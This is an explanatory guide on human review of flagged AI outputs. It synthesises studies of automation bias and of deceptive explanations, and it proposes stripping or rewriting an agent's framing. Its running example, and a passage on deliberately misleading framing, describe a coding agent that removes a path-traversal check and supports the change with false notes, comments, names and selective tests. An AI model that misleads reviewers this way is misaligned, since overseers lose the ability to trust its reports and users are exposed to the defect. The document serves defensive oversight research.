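# How human reviewers can check AI outputs without relying on the model's own account of them

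## The reviewer's task and how the model's account can steer it

Human review of flagged outputs is a common way to oversee an AI system. An automatic check or a person marks an output as suspicious, and a reviewer decides whether it is harmless. The output may be code, an answer to a question, or a log of what an AI agent did on a computer. Language models routinely explain what they did and why, and with code they usually supply comments, tests and a summary too. The reviewer therefore judges the output with the help of an account from the system under suspicion.

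The reviewer works through a queue of flagged items and can accept each one, reject it, or escalate it to someone with more time or knowledge. Reviewers have little time, partly because there is more to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what software practitioners write about reviewing, reports complaints that AI tools have multiplied the amount of code while the number of reviewers has stayed the same. Practitioners also complain that no human author formed the intent behind the code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it with nobody to ask. The model's explanation is the obvious substitute for an author's.

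It helps to distinguish the artefact from its framing. The artefact is the thing under review, such as the code, the answer or the log, without any commentary on it. Framing is everything the model supplies that guides how the reviewer reads the artefact, such as explanations, comments, summaries, confidence statements and tests the model wrote.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A defect is a real fault in an artefact, whether the model introduced it by mistake or on purpose. Once someone has established which artefacts have defects, every final verdict falls into one of four cells.

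| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact has a defect | Catch | Miss |
| Artefact is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate is the share of defective items that reviewers reject, or catches divided by catches plus misses. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they reject. The base rate is the share of flagged items that contain a defect. An escalated item can't be classified as a catch, miss, false alarm or correct acceptance until somebody settles it, and a team that leaves its escalations out of the count will look better than it is.

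Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that tests whether the function's result is right) written by a language model. The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). They were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones. On average, they took 97 seconds to wrongly accept an assertion and 123 seconds to correctly reject one.

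Half the assertions in that experiment were faulty. A real queue may have a much lower base rate, which changes how reliable a verdict is. Suppose that 1,000 flagged items include 50 with defects, and that reviewers work at the same two rates. They catch about 25 of the 50 and reject about 250 of the 950 sound items, so only one rejection in eleven is right. Among the items they accept, 3.5% still have a defect, down from 5% before review. The rates will differ for an agent's changes to a working system, which are very different from assertions about textbook functions, but the same calculation applies.

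### A change to a file-serving function

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, is working on a web service. One function in the service receives a file name, joins it to a directory path, and returns the file. Before opening the file, the function checks that the path is still inside the directory. The check matters because a file name can contain `..`, which means "go up one level". Without the check, a request for `../../config` could reach files outside the directory that nobody meant to publish. Security engineers call this fault path traversal.

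A developer asks the agent to simplify the function. The agent deletes the check and writes in its note that the check was redundant because the caller validates the path. An automatic scan flags the change, and it goes into the review queue.

The artefact here is the changed code. Whether it has a defect depends on facts that the changed lines do not show: which other parts of the program call this function, whether each of them validates the path, and whether their validation covers the same cases as the old check. A reviewer can find all this out by reading further. The note makes it tempting not to. And framing has more ways in than the note:

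- the note, with its reason for the deletion;
- comments in the code, such as "path already validated upstream" just above the line that opens the file;
- names, if the agent renames the variable `path` to `validated_path`, so that the reviewer meets the claim again at every use;
- the model's own tests, which may request only ordinary file names, and pass;
- the summary at the head of the pull request (the bundle of proposed changes that a reviewer approves), for example "removes redundant code, no change in behaviour";
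- a statement of confidence, such as "safe to merge".

These six pieces of support all come from one source, the agent. If the agent is wrong about the caller, the comment, the variable name and the choice of tests will probably reflect the same mistake, so a reviewer learns nothing about the caller from their agreement.

Most framing is accurate, which is a good part of why reviewers come to trust it. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their pull requests with the edits themselves and found consistently close agreement in meaning. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found that 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by five agents had descriptions clearly at odds with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. When they sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched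 descriptions by hand, 45.4% described changes that the code did not contain and 22.0% understated the scope of the change.

Their automatic score is rough. It compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, the kinds of file mentioned with the kinds the agent touched, and the wording with the type of task. On a validation sample, it found only 55% of the mismatches that human annotators had marked. It would also pass the agent's note in the file-serving example, because the note correctly describes the edit, which removed the check. The note's reason why the removal is safe may be false, but comparing the description with the edit cannot show whether it is.

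### Why reviewers lean on framing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias produces errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the system's wrong advice. A reviewer of the file-serving change makes an error of omission if they see every test pass and never think of a file name with `..` in it. If they do wonder about the missing check, but then read the note and accept the change, they make an error of commission.

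Much of the evidence on both errors comes from aviation and monitoring tasks that used automation without AI, though some comes from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the person accountable. Its causes include people's preference for mental shortcuts and their belief that the machine is more likely to be right than they are.

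Software developers would probably deny holding this belief. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, and 61.1% said they demand more evidence before approving the AI-written ones. These are self-reported attitudes, and practitioners may behave differently. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The results did not support an effect from labelling the revision as human or AI work, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

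Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong claim that the reviewer would have rejected, or rejected more often, without it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that over-reliance is a choice about effort more than a fixed mental flaw. A person with an AI's answer in front of them can do the task alone, check the answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, unlike the other two, but it leaves the person with a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task. If checking the explanation takes as long as the task itself, accepting the answer remains the most attractive option.

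One experiment gave 731 online workers mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its route on the maze. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 cells, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced this over-reliance, since following a line to the point where it crosses a wall is far easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. When the line changed colour at the wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

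An experiment with 200 participants appears to show the reverse. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. A simple classifier suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had weighed most. To score difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people agreed with one another when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

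*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. On easy biographies, the participants with highlights agreed with fewer wrong suggestions than those without. The advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies it had gone and had perhaps turned into a disadvantage. Even on the easy ones, both groups agreed with the wrong answer more often than people who saw no suggestion.

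The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes more work, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the reader cannot tell whether "physician" or "surgeon" fits better, and so has no basis for judging the highlights. Both experiments are old by AI standards and neither used a language model, but they studied how people allocate effort, which is less likely to have changed.

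The file-serving change resembles the large maze, because tracing every caller is tedious but ends in a definite answer. Unlike a route drawn through the maze, the agent's note doesn't identify any callers or lines of code, so it makes checking no easier and only gives the reviewer a reason to stop. A list of the callers, with the line where each one validates the path, would make checking easier, although the reviewer would still have to search for callers missing from the list. Explanations of that sort were scarce in 2023, when Helena Vasconcelos remarked in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that developers had few techniques whose results take substantially less work to verify than the task takes to do. Other flagged items, such as a log that looks odd but might be harmless, are closer to the hard biographies, and even a detailed explanation may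 not help with those.

### A model that is wrong and a model that misleads

In the maze experiments, whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly ran through a wall, so the explanation exposed the error. Reviewers cannot always count on this, and how far they can depends on why the model's account is false.

A model's remark that the caller validates the path may be an honest mistake. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the complete history of a 21,000-line program that Claude models wrote, tests included, and found at least one factual error in roughly one of every four or five of the model's replies to its user. Accuracy was 94.3% when the model reported or verified a fact, 91.1% when it explained an existing mechanism and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. The remark about the caller explains an existing mechanism, so if the rate from this one project carried over, which is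 a large assumption, about one such remark in eleven would be wrong.

A model is trying to mislead if its training or instructions lead it to produce framing that gets a defect past the reviewer. A model that has learned what wins approval falls between this case and an honest mistake, since training on human approval can make evaluators easier to mislead. Honest mistakes can occur anywhere, often near a contradiction that reveals them, such as a comment that does not match the code or a test that fails. Misleading framing avoids such contradictions. The tests omit the one file name that would expose the defect, and the note answers the question the reviewer was about to ask. Catch rates from experiments with honest mistakes are therefore more likely to overstate reviewers' ability to catch misleading work than to understate it.

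Direct evidence on deceptive explanations comes mainly from judgements of news. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, report on 589 people who judged headlines. The earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also includes a group who judged trivia statements, for a total of 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's feedback and could revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw a reason. Half of the feedback was deceptive. The researchers produced the deceptive reasons by having GPT-3, a model long since superseded, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." for false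 statements and the opposite for true ones, and then selecting among the results.

For headlines, a false label alone raised belief in false ones by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason pushed belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction. Deceptive explanations also moved ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. That last comparison was not part of the pre-registered plan, and it has a weakness: someone who already rates a headline correctly has little room to move towards the truth and plenty to move away from it. The comparison with bare labels does not suffer from this and is the sturdier finding. (The trivia half deserves some caution as well. One of the examples in the preprint counts "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, though flight recorders are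 orange.)

Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline were not protected by that knowledge, and with deceptive explanations they believed false headlines slightly more. People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the stated reason would not have established the label even if it were true. For true headlines, the effect was not statistically clear. This finding offers little help to the reviewer of the file-serving change, because the explanation "The check was redundant because the caller validates the path" is logically sound. If every caller validates the path as strictly as the old check did, the check was redundant. The reviewer has to test whether that premise is true, which examining the reasoning cannot do. Unlike the participants, who had only the headline and the feedback, the reviewer can read the rest of the program.

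Most experiments closer to an auditor's work test unintentional errors or do not test error at all. Kaufman and Murali used faulty assertions that older GPT models had produced by mistake. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations raised engineers' trust in a reviewing tool, but its design could not show whether they helped engineers notice a wrong recommendation. In one exception, described in the survey of earlier work in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT deliberately set to recommend MD5, an insecure method of scrambling data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' over-reliance.

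## Withholding the model's explanation

Telling reviewers to be careful with a model's explanation may not be enough. The participants who over-relied on ChatGPT's bad advice did so despite warnings. A blunter remedy is to hide the explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict based on the artefact, the original request and whatever evidence the team can gather without the model's help.

Because most explanations are accurate, withholding them will sometimes lead a reviewer to reject sound work, or to spend an hour finding out something that was in one line of the agent's note. Experiments in fact-checking, medicine and proposal screening have measured some of the benefits and drawbacks, but none tested the whole procedure on code.

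### What to remove and what to keep

Some framing is easy to remove because it is in a separate field, such as a pull request's summary or a commit message (the short text that a version-control system stores with each change). Other framing is part of the artefact itself. Code contains comments and variable names, and an agent's log alternates between commands and the agent's remarks about them.

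| Part of the submission | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Rationale, summary, commit message | Remove |
| Self-assessment and confidence, such as "safe to merge" | Remove |
| Comments that the model added or changed | Remove from the reviewer's copy |
| Comments that were there before | Keep |
| Names that the model changed | Restore the old names |
| The model's own tests and their results | Hold back until after the verdict |
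| The task specification, in the requester's words | Keep |
| The changed code and the rest of the program | Keep |
| The log of commands and their output | Keep, without the model's remarks |
| Documents that the model quoted | Keep the documents, or excerpts that someone else chose |

Before removing anything, the team saves the whole submission and computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The original stays locked until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, and the team then uses it to compare the model's claims with what the reviewer found. The team will merge the original, comments included, and a false comment can mislead the next person who edits the function. Somebody therefore still has to review the comments, the new names and the model's tests before the merge.

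A script should remove the model's explanation wherever possible, since it treats every item alike. When removal takes judgement, it should go to a person who won't review the same item, because whoever removes the explanation has read it. The audited model should not do the removal, because it could then control which of its claims the reviewer sees.

Stripping can also change how the program runs or how other tools handle it. Some comments tell other tools what to do, such as skip a line when checking for errors, and a Python program can read the descriptive text at the top of a function while it runs. The team should run the existing build and tests on both the original and the stripped copy. If the results differ, the reviewer would be judging a different program from the one that will be used.

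Logs need similar care because an agent can print its own text to them. A line like "all callers checked" may be the agent's own account even when it appears among command output. The useful part of a log is what the system recorded independently, such as the commands, changed files and error messages.

Labeling an item as model-written seems to matter less. Singh and colleagues found no support for an effect of such labels on developers' verdicts, and in a queue of model outputs the reviewer knows the source anyway. But a label such as "fixed by the security agent" also implies that the work is sound, which makes it closer to a statement of confidence. Reviewers lose little if it is removed.

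### The file-serving change before and after

If nothing is withheld, the reviewer of the file-serving function might receive something like the following. Minus signs mark lines the agent deleted, and plus signs mark lines it added.

```
Summary:  Removes redundant code, no change in behaviour
Note:     The check was redundant because the caller
          validates the path. Safe to merge.
Tests:    3 written by the agent, 3 passed

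  def serve_file(name):
-     path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
-     if not path.startswith(BASE + os.sep):
-         raise Forbidden()
-     return open(path, "rb")
+     # path already validated upstream
+     validated_path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
+     return open(validated_path, "rb")
```

After stripping, the same item looks like this:

```
Request:  "Simplify serve_file" (from the developer)
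Flag:     automatic scan, change to file access

  def serve_file(name):
-     path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
-     if not path.startswith(BASE + os.sep):
-         raise Forbidden()
+     path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
      return open(path, "rb")

Calls to serve_file, from a text search of the program:
          download.py, line 41
          preview.py,  line 88
          export.py,   line 17
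```

In the old version, `realpath` works out where a path containing `..` leads, and the next two lines reject any path outside the permitted directory. Restoring the old variable name makes the function's last line match the original, so that line no longer appears in the list of changes. The reviewer sees that the agent removed a security check and changed nothing else of substance.

The list of callers gives the reviewer new information. Without the agent's note, they might never think to check the callers and might reject a safe change. The list shows them where to look but not what they will find, so they still have to open three files. If `download.py` and `preview.py` validate the path but `export.py` passes on a name that a user typed, the change has a defect. The list may also be incomplete, since a text search misses a call that the program makes under another name.

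### Showing evidence without conclusions

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's account help people and which mislead them (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They asked online workers to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some workers had help from an AI assistant the team had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Its output always had the same structure, so the researchers could show some parts and hide others.

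The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. It was 62% or lower for 280 sentences, and the assistant was right on only 60.5% of those, judged against answers that trained fact-checkers had already established. These 280 sentences are a reasonable stand-in for a review queue, which also collects items that an automatic system could not settle.

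Ten separate groups of about 72 workers rated these sentences. One group had no help, and eight each saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The last group saw two outputs for each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. The table shows the share of correct ratings for five of the groups.

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
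|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | | |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | | |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The unassisted figure is 69.3% in one of the paper's captions but 67.3% in several places in the appendix, and only 67.3% fits the results for right and wrong verdicts.

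Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when it was right, but far less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained less when the assistant was right, but showed no sign of losing accuracy when it was wrong. Theirs was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences (*p* = .023), though the evidence is modest because the researchers compared nine forms with the same baseline. In a direct comparison, it was not clearly better than the full output. There is much stronger evidence that seeing the reasoning and verdicts reduced accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong (*p* < .001).

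Showing the verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, though accuracy on those sentences was somewhat lower. Adding the confidence score did produce over-reliance, even without any reasoning. The score was fairly well calibrated, meaning the assistant was right more often when the score was higher. An audited model's "safe to merge" has no guarantee of similar calibration, so there is even less reason to show it to reviewers.

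Jain and colleagues had also put the word "experimental" in the title of the box containing the assistant's output, and a note beneath it saying that the information could be misleading. Raters over-relied on the assistant despite these warnings, and paying them for accuracy did not help much. In further groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Larger rewards had worked in the maze experiments, but a wrong route is easier to recognise than a faulty argument about a factual claim.

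According to Jain and colleagues, Si and colleagues had already observed in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) that showing retrieved passages avoided over-reliance in general fact-checking. Si and colleagues also found that explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people too reluctant to accept correct advice. Similarly, the group with two opposing outputs showed no over-reliance but did no better than raters without help, perhaps because it had twice as much text to read as any other group.

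Search results alone did not help, so the assistant's choice of quotations seems to have mattered. A program had confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but such a check cannot detect whether the assistant left out a page that contradicted the quotations. An honest assistant's selection saves the reviewer time, but a model that is trying to mislead can use its selection as another way to frame the artefact. This is why the list of callers in the example comes from a text search, and why someone other than the audited model should choose the excerpts from a long document.

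Even true statements can do harm if they support a wrong verdict. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of people analysing chest X-rays with AI help, found that correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when its verdict was wrong. Correct explanations helped when the verdict was also correct. Deleting only the false sentences from the agent's note would therefore not solve the problem. The statement "`download.py` validates the path" may be true and still make the change look safe when the fault is in `export.py`.

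The results changed in a later round with the same pool of people. Unassisted raters got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference, and raters who saw the full output, including the confidence score, got 70.0% right. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though the better raters may also have been more likely to come back. Professional reviewers presumably resemble the experienced raters more than the new ones. If so, seeing a model's reasoning would help them little and could make them less accurate.

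Asking several people made a bigger difference than any change to the display. In a further run where raters saw only search results and quotations, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 84.5% of the time. Hiding the assistant's conclusions may have helped, because the raters could not all be misled by the same argument, but the run did not test this.

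### How much a correct explanation is worth

Jain and colleagues mostly compared an AI's help with no help. A reviewer who will see a model's verdict anyway needs to know what the explanation adds to it. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five medicines by dividing 100 percentage points between them. The students then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and could divide the points again. Half of the students also saw the AI's reasoning. In total, the students made 3,855 decisions.

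The researchers measured accuracy as the final percentage a student assigned to the correct medicine, not as the share of correct decisions. When the AI was right, explanations raised this percentage by 6.3 points, from 87.4 to 93.7. When it was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3 to 9.4. Because the AI was right in most cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average.

The 14.3% figure comes from students who saw a wrong recommendation without any explanation. The recommendation alone left them with very little confidence in the correct medicine. Hiding a model's reasons while still showing its conclusion would therefore remove only part of the problem.

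The average also hides opposite effects on two groups. Among students who had favoured the wrong medicine before seeing correct advice, an explanation raised the final percentage on the right one from 74.6 to 88.4. Among students who had favoured the right medicine before seeing wrong advice, it lowered that percentage from 35.7 to 21.3. An audit depends most on people in this second group, who start with the correct answer. The wrong advice moved them well away from that answer even without an explanation, and the explanation moved them further.

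Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of belief. Let *p* be the probability that a student first gives to the medicine the AI goes on to recommend, and *μ* the AI's accuracy, with its errors spread evenly over the other four medicines. After the recommendation, the student's odds on that medicine are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [4*μ* / (1 − *μ*)] × e^(*λq*),

where *q* is how good the explanation seems and *λ* is how strongly the student responds to that. Without an explanation, the last term is 1. At an accuracy of 73%, the middle term is about 10.8. A student who gave the AI's choice 5% should therefore raise it to 36%. If a fluent explanation doubles its weight, the student arrives at 53% and now favours the AI's choice, although the explanation may contain no new fact about the patient.

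The formula assumes that explanations sound equally good whether the recommendation is right or wrong. If so, fluency is no evidence of accuracy, and the student is mistaken to give it any weight. The assumption is plausible for a model that makes honest errors, but a misleading model could do more harm by producing its most convincing explanations for the items that have defects.

Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by adding up the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised average certainty from 0.840 to 0.886. In a review queue, this could affect escalation as well as verdicts, because a reviewer who feels certain has less reason to escalate.

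Some students saw percentages, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, while others saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected the percentages to make people more cautious. But when the advice was wrong, adding an explanation made students do 6.6 points worse if they saw percentages and 3.1 points worse if they saw a single recommendation, and the researchers concluded that stating uncertainty backfires. That conclusion may be too strong, because even when wrong advice came with an explanation, students who saw percentages put 11.6% on the correct medicine, against 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. The percentages seem to have protected students from wrong advice, and the explanation undid some of that protection.

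### Recommendations with and without reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions to a competition for health projects. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a submission should go on to the next stage. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

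Evaluators who saw the AI's rationale followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendations. The versions of the paper differ on whether evaluators with a rationale did better than those without AI. In the 2025 conference version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In the latest version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and they rejected more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

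In this case the explanations led to too many rejections. A coding agent's note argues for acceptance, so reviewers who followed it as readily would miss faults. The comparison is also imperfect because the panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a test that shows whether a file leaks.

An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separates factual criteria from subjective ones. The AI's rationale made no significant difference to how often people followed its recommendations on factual criteria, but on subjective criteria they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when a rationale was included. This held for both the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. Withholding the rationale may therefore help more with items that depend on judgement, such as an odd-looking log, than with the file-serving change.

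Mouse activity provided slight evidence that explanations can prompt scrutiny as well as compliance. When the AI recommended failing a submission on factual grounds, people who clicked more within its advice were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown its rationale. These people may have been more sceptical to begin with, but a false reason about a checkable fact does give an attentive reader something to refute.

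*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reached a similar overall result in another large experiment. Written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions, but their decisions were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the text was. Outside medicine, then, reviewers may lose almost nothing by not reading the explanation.

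### When withholding pays

Where explanations do have some benefit, the decision depends on how often the model's account is wrong and how much more a miss costs than a false alarm. The medical results can illustrate the calculation, although nothing suggests that code reviewers would show the same effects. Let *w* be the share of flagged items on which the model's account is wrong, and suppose that a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm. Withholding the explanation loses 6.3 points on each item where the account is right and saves 4.9 points, each worth *r* times as much, where it is wrong. It therefore pays when

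4.9*rw* > 6.3(1 − *w*), or *w* > 6.3 / (6.3 + 4.9*r*).

If the model presents every item as harmless, its account is wrong exactly when the item has a defect, so *w* is the base rate of defects. The figures from Jain and colleagues give a second estimate. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts to the quoted evidence gained about 6.7 points when the assistant was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong.

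| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Break-even base rate, medical figures | Break-even base rate, fact-checking figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 7% |
| 20 | 6% | 2% |

In the queue of 1,000 flagged items with 50 defects, the medical figures imply that withholding explanations would cause about 60 extra false alarms and prevent two or three misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 24 false alarms. With the fact-checking figures, the threshold falls to about seven. If a false alarm takes half an hour of an engineer's time, a miss that publishes the company's configuration files would easily exceed both thresholds, while one that leaves a misaligned button on an internal page would be unlikely to reach either.

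These numbers are rough because the medical accuracy figures are average probabilities, and the calculation treats wrong answers of any kind in both experiments as misses or false alarms. The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's time. Jain and colleagues found that every form of assistance slowed raters down, with search results and evidence among the slowest, perhaps because people opened the linked pages. A team that has measured its own catch and false alarm rates with and without explanations should use those instead.

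The benefit of an explanation also varies from item to item. A reviewer loses almost nothing without one if checking it is as hard as doing the task, as it was in a reading-comprehension experiment that Stanford HAI describes. An explanation that names a file and a line number can save the reviewer substantial work, and the team can keep most of that benefit by giving the reviewer the location but not the model's claim about what is there.

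As a different compromise, Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively. They estimate that always showing them achieves 52% of the benefit of an ideal policy. Showing them only when the AI's confidence is in its top 15% would achieve 70%, and showing them mainly to less competent doctors would achieve 75%. The confidence rule suits a medical AI whose confidence someone has checked, but in an audit, the suspect model could get its explanation shown by expressing high confidence. Selecting by reviewer avoids that problem, but it shows explanations mainly to the people who most need them and are least able to notice when they are false.

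### An adviser's explanation and an author's

In nearly all these experiments, the model was explaining work it had not produced. GPT-4o had not written the medical cases, and GPT-4 had not designed the health projects. The study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to an audit, because Gemini had produced the sentences and the fact-checking assistant was also a version of Gemini. But the assistant's task was to judge the sentences, not to defend them. A coding agent's note, by contrast, explains work the agent did itself.

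Withholding the explanation can deprive the reviewer of more information when the model is an author than when it is an adviser. An adviser looks at the same case as the person it advises, so in principle its reasoning adds nothing that the person could not work out. An author's explanation may include facts that the artefact doesn't show, such as which instruction led to a change or which other approaches failed. The reviewer can find some of these in the task specification and the raw log. For the rest, the reviewer can write down a specific question and escalate the item, and whoever takes it over can look for the answer in the saved original and check it.

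A model's explanation is also more dangerous when the model wrote the output, because a model that planted a defect knows where it is. The losses of 4.9 and 19 points come from advisers' accidental errors, so a deliberately misleading explanation could well do more harm. Withholding the explanation would then be worthwhile at a lower base rate.

The experiments also hid text that was easy to separate from the work under review. They did not measure the effect of removing comments or restoring variable names, and code stripped this way may be less misleading but also harder to understand. A team can test whether stripping helps by giving some reviewers the stripped copy and others the full submission, using items it already knows to be defective or sound.

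## Rewriting the explanation with a trusted model

Reviewers lose little without the agent's explanation when the request makes the purpose of a change clear, as "Simplify serve_file" does. But if the agent edits fourteen files in response to "get the nightly build working again", a reviewer without the explanation has to guess what each edit was for before judging whether it is right. In such cases, the team can keep the explanation's factual content but change its form. A trusted model, meaning a second model that the auditors have separate grounds to rely on, rewrites the explanation as a list of claims and notes where a reviewer can check each one.

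The trusted model is often weaker than the audited one, but this matters less here than it would for writing the code, because finding a claim in a note and a line in a file is fairly easy. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch problems when they read explanations rewritten this way. The existing evidence covers parts of the procedure, such as neutral wording and pointers to sources. In the closest result, quoted evidence helped fact-checkers when they couldn't see the assistant's reasoning.

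### From an account to a list of claims

1. A script collects the note, the summary, the commit messages and any new comments, and numbers every sentence.
2. The trusted model writes out each factual claim separately, in the original words where possible, with the number of the sentence it comes from.
3. It drops evaluative language such as "safe", "clean" or "redundant", and merges repetitions of the same claim.
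4. It attaches the place in the artefact where the reviewer can check the claim, such as a file and line or an entry in the log.
5. It marks a claim as "cannot be checked" if it finds no such place.
6. A person who won't review the item compares a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

Because the sentences are numbered, a script can check that the trusted model either extracted a claim from each one or dropped it as evaluative. The input should include commit messages because they may be more exact than the summary. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits better than people did, while people were better at summarising a whole pull request.

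For the file-serving change, the reviewer's copy might look like this:

```
Purpose, according to the agent: simplify serve_file
by removing a check

Claim 1:   "the caller validates the path"
Check at:  download.py, line 41
           preview.py,  line 88
           export.py,   line 17
Mismatch:  the note has one caller, the program has three

Claim 2:   "no change in behaviour"
Check at:  the two deleted lines that reject outside paths
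Mismatch:  serve_file itself no longer rejects them, so the
           claim depends on claim 1 holding for every caller
```

The rewrite lists the same three callers as the stripped copy and adds what the reviewer should expect to find there. It drops "safe to merge" and has no separate entries for the agent's comment and new variable name, because they only repeat claim 1. If the note had also said that the old check caused errors for users, and no log or bug report recorded any, the rewrite would mark that claim "cannot be checked".

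### Which claims should survive

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) offers a test for deciding what to keep. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld were trying to explain confusing experimental results. Many experiments found that explanations made people trust an AI more without improving their decisions. The clear successes, where a person and an AI together did better than either alone, came from tasks where people could use the explanation to check the answer, such as mazes and factual questions with a passage from a trusted source. Highlighting the words that had influenced a classifier's output usually gave people nothing to check.

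Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest path. An AI names an exit and draws a path to it. The drawing proves that the exit is reachable, but the reader still has to work out whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. Similarly, if a rewrite of the explanation for the file-serving change supports "the caller validates the path" with a pointer to `download.py` alone, it gives the reviewer almost no information about `export.py`. The entry needs to list every caller, or at least include a warning that the list is incomplete.

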